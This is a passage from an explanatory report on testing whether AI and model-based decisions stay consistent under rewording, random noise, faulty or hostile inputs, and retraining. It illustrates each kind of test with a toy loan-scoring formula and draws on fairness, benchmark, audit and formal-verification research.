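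Suppose a panel decides that every 1,000 difference in income puts two otherwise identical applicants 0.01 apart. If the language model approves our applicant, who earns 40,000, with probability 0.4, it must approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns 45,000 with a probability between 0.35 and 0.45. Two letters that state the same facts are at distance 0, so the model must approve them with equal probability.

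A lender who refuses everyone would still satisfy the condition, so Dwork and colleagues have the lender choose, from all the rules that satisfy it, the one with the smallest expected loss to itself.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the distances or a civil rights organisation proposing them, with the distances public and open to revision. They concede that justifying such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their approach. They point out that lenders already have one in the credit score, but a lender that tested its decisions against its own score would be judging them by a standard it had set itself.

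*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the principle of treating similar cases alike is empty until someone supplies a substantive view of what makes two cases similar, so using it to define fairness is circular. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), similarity between people is an essentially contested idea, and any practical measure of it will probably leave out something important.

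These objections seem right against a definition of fairness, but they are weaker against a test. A lender that publishes its distances has committed itself to a standard that outsiders can check, even if they would have chosen different distances. Few people would argue that the distance between a letter and a rephrased version of it should be anything other than 0.

Testers can also get distances without writing a complete theory of lending. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) builds an approximate measure from the judgements of a trusted human arbiter, using distances from a few representative people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to rate a small sample of pairs, and acknowledges that no sample can guarantee similar treatment for every pair. This limit is acceptable for testing, because every test relies on a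 sample.

### Why a yes/no rule must split near-identical cases

If facts such as income vary continuously, no fixed yes/no rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition unless it gives everyone the same answer. A row of 1,000 files could lead in equal steps from an applicant the lender refuses to one it approves, and somewhere in that row two neighbours must get different decisions. With a million files this would still happen, and the neighbours would be even closer. For example, the applicants on 41,900 and 42,000 are 0.001 apart on the panel's scale, and the formula refuses one and approves the other.

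Dwork and colleagues avoid this by randomising decisions, so that the probability of approval changes gradually between similar applicants instead of switching abruptly from no to yes. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this makes decisions less reliable, because a lender using a randomised rule may treat the same person differently on each application. They study how to turn such a rule into a fixed one that still treats similar people similarly.

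Their simplest method is to draw one random threshold between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose approval probability reaches it. Two applicants with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.42 get different decisions only if the threshold falls between them, which has a 2% chance. An earlier method in effect drew a separate threshold for each applicant, and it would give the same two applicants different decisions 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that this earlier method can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for each person. A lender that saves each applicant's first random decision and reuses it has the same problem, because similar applicants still get unrelated decisions even though each applicant's own decision is repeatable.

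However, the single threshold makes the total number of approvals depend heavily on one draw, and some similar applicants still get different decisions. Wu and colleagues prove that if the lender chooses at random among N fixed rules, there will always be a pair of very similar applicants whose probability of getting different decisions is roughly 1/N or more.

A tester will therefore find split pairs in any system that approves some people and rejects others, so counting them is of little use for judging quality. Comparing the scores within each pair is more useful. The applicants on either side of 42,000 score −0.005 and 0, so the formula treated them almost identically. If two such files had scored −0.6 and 0.5, something would be badly wrong. For a language model, testers can use the approval probability estimated from repeated runs as the score, so the test report should give this probability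 for every variant and its distance from the level at which the decision changes.

Scores also reveal effects that don't change a decision. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) note in *Compared to What?* that a drop in the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.85 usually doesn't change the outcome. They asked the model Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by about 0.5. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than an ordinary paraphrase did, because most biographies were far from the decision boundary. In a loan decision, the same shift would lower one applicant's probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.92 and another's from 0.50 to 0.38, so nearly all of its effect on decisions would fall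 on applicants close to the boundary.

Rewording, too, changes decisions mostly in hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models classify texts under 64 differently worded prompts. The labels generally varied more across prompts on texts where human coders had also disagreed. Such flips are still a problem, but a test should include plenty of borderline files and report them separately, because a flip on a file that every loan officer would approve is much more alarming.

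### Running the test and subtracting the noise

The tester starts with a sample of real files and writes several variants of each. A language model can draft them, but people who know lending should confirm, without seeing the system's decisions, that each variant states the same facts as the original. They will probably reject many. When Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of related questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of elementary questions, they threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task or trouble with automatic grading.

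Next, the tester runs every version, including the original, the same number of times and mixes the runs together so that busy hours on the server affect all versions alike. One run per version is not enough. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that single runs can make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

The effects of wording and chance are easy to separate. Suppose the model approves a file with probability p and its variant with probability q. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the variant with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtract the average of those last two figures from the first, and what remains is

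p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If an applicant's two letters have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, two runs on different letters disagree 34% of the time. Two runs on the same letter disagree 18% of the time for the first letter and 42% for the second, an average of 30%. The excess of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two approval probabilities.

Saying that rewording changed 34% of decisions would greatly exaggerate its effect, because 30 of those 34 points would have appeared without any rewording. But reporting only the remaining 4 points would understate the effect, since the second letter lowers the applicant's probability of approval by 20 points, so it is best to report p − q as well. The squared figure is still useful when averaged over many files. If a rewording raises the probability of approval by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowers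 it by 0.2 for the other half, the average of p − q is zero, while the average of (p − q)² is still 0.04.

Small samples can bias the calculation. With ten runs of each letter, squaring the difference between the observed approval rates gives 0.07 on average instead of 0.04, because chance differences don't cancel out once they are squared. Counting disagreements between distinct pairs of runs, as in the formula, avoids this bias, though the result will sometimes be slightly negative. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 on a single file needs about 60 runs of each letter. It is usually better to spread the runs over many files, unless a particular applicant has complained.

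Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, describes a study in which a Gemini model read company reports and earnings calls and recommended buying, holding or selling each stock. Running the model again on the same text changed 9% to 11% of recommendations. Giving it a 20-point AI-written summary instead of the full text changed between a quarter and a third, so most of those changes came from using the summary. Some of them may be reasonable, because a summary leaves out facts. Klement goes too far in treating the changes on a re-run as hallucinations, since "buy" and "hold" can both be defensible for the same stock.

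A test for bias has to account for the effect of rewording as well as chance. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the gender result is not clear evidence of bias. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a benchmark that alters the gender and style of patient descriptions, had reported that such changes influenced models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues retested two Llama models on 100 of its descriptions, which gave 24 combinations of change, medical question and model. In 14 of them the effect was larger than run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that altered an equal share of the text. The shares have to be equal because rewording more of the text can change more answers. On one question,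 the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that a model responds to gender in particular, a tester must find that changing the gender affects its decisions more than paraphrasing does. An effect larger than the noise is enough to show that the decisions are unstable, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis depends on phrasing even if gender played no part. The null results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a test with only 100 descriptions could miss a real effect and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning.

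### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google combined repeated runs with closely related questions in one benchmark. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture without changing the skill tested or the difficulty. In one seed question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The right answer can differ within a family, so the benchmark tests whether a model handles similar cases equally well, which is a little broader than whether it gives them the same decision.

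The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, without tools. Their main measure, family pass^4, extends the pass^k of the previous section to a family. It is the chance that four runs on each of the four questions, 16 in all, are correct:

family pass^4 = Π C(cⱼ, 4)/C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of correct runs out of six on question j, and Π means multiplying over the four questions. It is a harsh measure. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores 0.33 on that family, and one that misses the same question three times scores 0.

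| | Accuracy on a single run | pass^4 on one question | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences in ordinary accuracy became large ones: Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single run and by 29.4 points on whole families. (Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without refusals, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.)

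Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others. The split varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so its answers rarely varied between right and wrong, and it failed the same few questions every time. Testing neighbouring questions revealed much that repeating its runs would have missed.

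This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that lack of ability is rarely why the leading models fail these tasks. They base that conclusion on the top models having solved nearly every family at least once. But a family counts as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeds on any of its four questions, and a single success is weak evidence that the model can answer the other three.

Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions. If its failures were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, but it was actually 80.5%. For the top 12 models, the actual family score was between 1.9 and 7.8 points higher than independent failures would produce. When one of these models failed anything in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions. A lender that checks a single wording of each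 file therefore learns rather little about how the model would handle the other wordings.

Different models tended to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three produced 11 wrong answers in total. Reviewers had judged all four to be the same task. Cases that look alike to people may not be alike for a model, and switching to another supplier's model will not necessarily help.

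The scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts, and they used seven models to filter the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

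The word "elementary" also needs qualifying. On the final seeds, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct, slightly below the single-run accuracy of the best dozen models on the whole exam. Nobody asked people to answer repeatedly or to try the variants, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores.

For a lender, the results on text are the most relevant. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and on families without images the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about vision. A lender whose files consist of text and numbers may therefore get somewhat more stable decisions by paying for longer reasoning.

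### When the changed detail is relevant but noisy

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) audited financial advice by changing a detail that an adviser ought to consider, the client's willingness to take financial risk. It drew on a US survey that asked the same people about this in 2007 and again in 2009, on a four-level scale, and 41% of them chose a different answer the second time. The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households and asked seven models what share of each household's savings to put in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping the rest of the profile the same.

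The models were reliable in the narrow sense that they gave similar advice when sent an identical prompt twice. The recommended share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. They were also very responsive to a single answer on the form. When only the risk answer could vary, the share moved by 10 to 16 points on average. That average includes households that gave the same answer both times, and among those whose answer changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. Rewording the prompt or setting the temperature to zero made little difference to the size of these swings.

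Is that a fault? An adviser who ignored a client's attitude to risk would be a bad one, so some movement is right. The trouble is that people's answers are a poor measure of their attitudes. Bakshi and colleagues work out how much to discount an answer by treating it as a true attitude plus random error. The best estimate of the attitude starts from what the client's other facts would predict and moves towards the stated answer by a fraction

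λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

Here the correlation between a person's two answers (ρ) is 0.47, and the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain (R²) is 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If a client's age, income and wealth predict level 2 and the client ticks level 3, the best estimate is 2.33.

The models discounted much less than that. When Bakshi and colleagues told them that answers to this question were very reliable, five of the seven responded almost exactly as they had without this information, and the two Claude models responded only somewhat more strongly. By this estimate, the advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

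The researchers stress that this multiple depends on assumptions. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. If the true reliability of the answers were 0.8, six models would overreact by only 30% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would hardly overreact at all. The calculation also assumes that a model told to trust an answer will give it full weight. The audit did not measure harm or find that the models advise worse than people do.

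In the terms of Dwork and colleagues, the dispute is about the distance between the two clients, or how similar they are. They look quite different to someone who takes the answers at face value, but effectively the same to someone who thinks people tick these boxes half at random. The models' sensitivity to the answer seems less of a fault than the practice of letting one answer decide so much.

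The remedies that Bakshi and colleagues tried support this reading. Adding a line to the prompt about how unreliable the answers are reduced the swings for most models, but it also pushed the advice for all clients towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had refused all risk got advice to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Asking the client a clarifying question worked far better. In a scripted test, each client's new answer was one level away from the old one, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. After one question, if the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, the advice moved as far as before, or slightly further. Real clients will be vaguer than the scripted ones, so these results are the best case.

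The loan formula has the same weakness. If our applicant guesses a debt ratio of 22% instead of 25%, the score rises from −0.1 to 0.02, and the lender approves the loan. The formula should take debt into account, so a sensible lender would ask for bank statements to check the figure.

### Irrelevant details in medicine and law

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether a patient's gender or tone changes the medical advice given. They took cases from four sources, removed those where gender was relevant, and wrote versions that swapped or deleted the patient's gender. For two of the sources, they also added versions in an emotional or uncertain tone. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

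On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With the emotional tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9.

A rewrite might have accidentally altered the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of change, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, but MedGemma-27B's fell by only 1.3. The physicians' accuracy changed by just 0.8 points, though the comparison favors them because the researchers chose these cases for the consistency of the physicians' decisions.

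The losses are unlikely to be run-to-run noise, which would affect the original texts as much as the rewritten ones. It is less clear that tone or gender itself caused them, because the benchmark has no neutral paraphrase to compare with, and the reanalysis by Yang and colleagues shows how much that can matter. All five models are also much weaker than current ones. Even so, the model that scored best on the original texts was not the steadiest, so for a hospital, accuracy on clean cases is a poor guide to how a model will handle the way patients actually write.

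Language models are sometimes more stable than human judges. *Judge AI* (2026) reused the facts of a real court case and varied the strength of the relevant precedent, which should affect the outcome, and how sympathetic the defendant was, which legally should not. Sympathy for the defendant influenced professional judges but not the language models, which resembled law students in this respect. The models therefore did better than the judges by the standard of an invariance test, though anyone who believes a good judge should leave some room for mercy would rate the judges higher.

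## Testing decisions under faulty, unfamiliar or hostile conditions

The tests in the previous section made small, ordinary changes to a file. Robustness concerns changes that are larger, rarer, or chosen by someone who wants a wrong decision, and an average flip rate can be badly misleading for these. Suppose our applicant's recorded income (in thousands) and debt ratio can each be wrong by up to 1, and the years in the job by up to half a year. If the errors are random and spread evenly across those ranges, the formula approves the loan about once in 75 times, but an applicant who chooses the errors can change the file to (41, 24, 4.5), which scores 0.04 and is approved every time.

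To judge robustness, the tester has to find the worst effect that any change within a stated range could have. A flip rate of 1.3% is not enough to show this, though it would look reassuring in a test report.

### Three kinds of adverse condition

Faulty data are the easiest to test because the tester can create the faults, by blanking each field in turn or entering it in the wrong unit. The loan formula handles wrong units very badly. An income typed as 40,000 instead of 40 gives our applicant a score of nearly 2,000. Entering 48 months in the job instead of 4 years gives 4.3, and a debt ratio of 0.25 instead of 25 gives 0.89. All three errors lead to approval by a wide margin. A simple range check would catch the income error but could miss the job error, because some people do spend 48 years in one job. As with the blank debt ratio, the system should refer such a file to a person. Most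 models in the Princeton study coped well with failing tools, but a failing tool, unlike a wrong unit, often signals the fault. It is best to report each fault separately, because an average means little if one branch office makes the same mistake on every file.

An unfamiliar case can be accurately recorded and still be one the system's makers did not anticipate. An applicant who earns 200,000, spends 180% of it on debt and started work today scores 10 − 7.2 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.3, so the formula approves the loan even though the applicant's repayments already exceed their income. To test for this, the lender can collect files from groups missing from the training data, such as the self-employed, and compare the system's decisions with those of experienced loan officers.

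Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned to recognise traffic signs from German photographs. It classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed from the Belgian and Chinese sets every type of sign that the German data lacked. Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods, developers should use clearly defined attributes to specify a network's domain, the set of inputs it is for. A lender with such a definition can at least send any case outside the domain to a person.

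Hostile inputs first attracted wide attention in image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites papers from 2013 and 2014 on how an attacker can usually make a network mislabel a correctly classified picture with changes too small for people to see. Part of the reason is that each picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If a score gave them all equal weight and each could change by up to the same tiny amount, changing them all as harmfully as possible would move the score 672 times as far as random changes typically do. Real networks are more complicated, but this difference shows why withstanding random noise is weak evidence that a network will withstand an attack.

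Developers responded by adding misleading examples to the training data, which helped. They also tried many other defences that stronger attacks later broke. Language models are now in a similar position. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025, and reports that new attacks appear more often than updates to the defences. Paper counts are a crude measure, and it matters more that most of these defences come with no provable guarantee. For our lender, the exposed part of the file is the covering letter, which an applicant can write to influence the model instead of informing the lender. A blunt but effective precaution is to give the model only figures that the lender has checked.

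### Testing and proof

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) sorts assessment methods into statistical, empirical and formal ones. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement, and formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole range of inputs. In the workflow it sets out, the tester states the goals and how to measure them, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and goes back a step if the system has not met the goals. The overview defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No real system could do this, so the important step is the first one, when someone has to specify the circumstances.

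If 300 trials produce no flip, the 1% limit on the flip rate holds only for changes drawn in the same way as the trials. It doesn't hold against an attacker, who searches for the changes that cause a flip. According to Cohen and colleagues, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A formal method can show more because it covers every point in the range. According to ISO/IEC, it ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or an inconclusive result.

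An annual competition between verification tools allows a rare direct comparison of sampling with proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples points from the input range, searches around the most extreme results and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) credits SobolBox with 1,122 of these results when only exact violations count as counterexamples. When a tolerance of one millionth is allowed for rounding, 382 of them count as errors. All 1,493 proofs from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, were accepted under both rules.

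### A guarantee for the loan formula

Proof is easy for the loan formula. Suppose each of the three inputs may be off by 0.5. The score then moves by at most

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

so it must lie between −0.195 and −0.005. Every file in that range gets a refusal, whoever chooses the errors. This one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many files, and it also serves as an explanation of a kind, since it states conditions that are sufficient for refusal.

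If income and debt may each be off by 1 and years by 0.5, the score can move by up to 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.14. The score can then be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.04, so the guarantee fails. The file (41, 24, 4.5) is a counterexample.

If the same error limit applies to all three inputs, the decision is safe as long as each input is off by less than 0.1/(0.05 + 0.04 + 0.1), or about 0.53. The straight-line distance from the inputs to the nearest point on the decision boundary is 0.1/√(0.05² + 0.04² + 0.1²), or about 0.84.

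### Carrying bounds through a neural network

A neural network chains many such formulas together. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. Interval bound propagation bounds the network's output by calculating the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer can take, using those intervals as the inputs to the second layer, and repeating this for each later layer. The final interval contains every possible output, but it may be much wider than the actual range of outputs.

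Suppose a tiny network has two units, max(0, income − 38) and max(0, income − 39). It subtracts the second from the first and approves if the result is 0 or more. For any income from 39 to 41, the result is exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first unit between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. It then bounds the difference between −1 and 3, which cannot guarantee approval, because it treats the units as independent even though both depend on the same income.

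Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by writing each unit as a function of the input. Here the units are income − 38 and income − 39, and subtracting the second from the first gives 1. When a unit's sum can be either positive or negative, its graph has a bend, so the tool encloses the graph between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again.

Another solution, called branch and bound, is to split the range and treat each part separately. Plain intervals put the result between 0 and 2 both for incomes from 39 to 40 and for incomes from 40 to 41, so a single split proves approval. The weakness of branch and bound is that the number of parts can double with every further split. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine it with linear bounds and run both on graphics processors.

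Exact methods always determine whether a decision is safe if they run long enough, but this may take far more time than is available. Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a safe decision.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without looking inside the model. The operator makes many copies of a case, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every input, and takes the decision that the model gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that decision on a noisy copy and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed decision stays the same for every change to the case with a straight-line length below

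R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

With σ = 1, the loan formula refuses about 80% of noisy copies of our applicant's file and approves 20%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, the radius R is 0.84, which is exactly the distance to the boundary calculated above. The proof is based on the model that would be easiest to flip among all those with these probabilities, which is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the change. For that model, a change of length d lowers the probability of refusal from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which falls to one half when d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The loan formula also has a flat boundary, so its guarantee is exact. For a model with a curved boundary, the guarantee may be too cautious.

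Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it from samples. If the model refuses 800 of 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.78 with 95% confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 0.77. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each case requires many runs of the model. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so a lender that certifies a decision with noise and then makes the decision without it has no guarantee. The noise can only be added to numbers, so this version of the method cannot be applied directly to the words of a covering letter.

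### What tools can certify now

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on networks with anything from about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to 138 million. The winner, again α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied greatly with the kind of network:

| Network | Parameters | What may change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
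|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every pixel, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel, by 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | every pixel | 139 | 38 | 23 |
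| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no trouble with the largest network, but there were only 18 problems, and some changed only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind language models, are much harder. The ones in the table have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. α,β-CROWN did no better on them than the year before, when it proved 125 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That could be a breakthrough, but the test excludes nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that reports proofs of false properties would go undetected.

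Current tools can readily verify a network that scores loans from a handful of figures. The closest comparison is a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units and five inputs. Early attempts to verify 186 properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues allowed just under two minutes for each problem, and three tools solved them all.

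*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that formal verification still works only on small networks, which rules out large language models for now. The paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Verification tools also need the model's parameters, which a provider may keep secret from a lender that rents its model.

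Verification tools have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. These counts may miss some false proofs, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that others can check.

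### What a guarantee leaves out

A guarantee covers only the range it states. Ours allows an error of 0.5 in the debt ratio, but if the software records a blank as zero, the error is 25. It also covers only one applicant, so the next file needs its own proof. Some ranges are tiny. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a robot's camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

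ISO/IEC notes that developers can specify properties for all valid inputs at once when the inputs have a clear meaning, as income and debt do. The directional tests in the previous section are good candidates for this approach. The signs in the loan formula show that more debt never raises a score, and some of the aircraft-wear problems require a similar proof about a network.

Numerical distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning, even for three plain figures. If the lender recorded time in the job in months, our applicant's distance from the boundary would be 1.55 instead of 0.84, although neither the applicant nor the decision would have changed. The problem is much worse with text. To build the sentence problems in the table, researchers made variants of a sentence that kept its meaning, had a language model turn each one into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around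 those lists. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and an ordinary paraphrase may lie outside the box. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

Researchers can describe a meaningful change to an input with a few numbers, then verify a network's decisions over a range of those numbers. One set of problems used a second network to slant handwritten digits by varying amounts. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and refuted the other 8. These proofs apply to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the second network reproduces it accurately.

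Rounding is a problem for verification, as it was for repeated runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but the deployed network rounds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof with a very small margin, like the −0.005 in our loan example, is worth rechecking if the deployed model uses low-precision numbers.

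### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The lender that refuses everyone is perfectly robust as well as perfectly stable. In the smoothing formula, R becomes infinite only when p_A reaches 1, which requires the model to give the same answer almost everywhere. Because a model can be robust without being accurate, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a system gets right with a guarantee that its answer won't change within a stated radius.

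Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, and ordinary accuracy tends to fall with it. Cohen and colleagues smoothed classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that no other certified method could then handle. A radius of 1 would allow, for example, a thousand pixels to change by 8/255 each. Their best classifier at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%, while their best at a radius of 3 had 12% and 44%. Ladner and colleagues report a similar pattern without smoothing. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel classified 83.5% of small images correctly, and the same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several theoretical results that point to an inherent trade-off for smoothed models.

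Part of the apparent loss in performance, though, comes from the methods of proof. At 2/255, a wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for the narrower one. The wider network could be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images and only 6.6% of the narrower one's. On a harder set of images, the wider network had slightly higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

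Something similar may be true of smoothing. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) acknowledges that the known limits seem to rule out combining robustness and accuracy, but cites work that certified a larger radius by using more information about the model. A better certificate of this kind does not reduce accuracy, because the model stays the same. Nobody has shown that such improvements would close the whole gap.

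Some conflict between accuracy and stability is unavoidable when two cases deserve different decisions but lie within the guaranteed distance of each other, because no system can decide both correctly and hold both decisions steady over that distance. Photographs of cats and dogs are presumably never that close. Some loan applicants are, like the pair earning 41,900 and 42,000, so a lender that insists on a guarantee for every file must get some of them wrong. The lender could instead send every file with a score between −0.095 and 0.095 to a loan officer, which would take staff time but not reduce accuracy. Our applicant scored −0.1, just outside that range, and so would not be reviewed.

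## Keeping decisions the same when the model is retrained or replaced

Suppose the lender retrains its formula on another year of repayments. The three weights stay the same, but the constant changes from −1.5 to −1.4. Our applicant now scores 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 0, so the lender approves the loan it refused last week, although the applicant's income, debts and job have not changed. Everyone else whose old score was at least −0.1 but below 0 is now approved too. The guarantee from the previous section, that errors of up to 0.5 in each input could not change the refusal, no longer holds because it was proved only for the old formula.

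Each formula always gives the same output for the same input, so running either one twice would not reveal the change. Version agreement has failed, and the lender can check it only by comparing the two formulas.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theorists measure how much a trained model depends on any single training example, and they call this algorithmic stability. In the strictest version, a training method has uniform stability β if deleting any one example from any training set changes the loss on any case by at most β. (The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is.) In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved that a small β keeps the error on new cases close to the error on the training data. If losses lie between 0 and M and the training set has m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

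error on new cases ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

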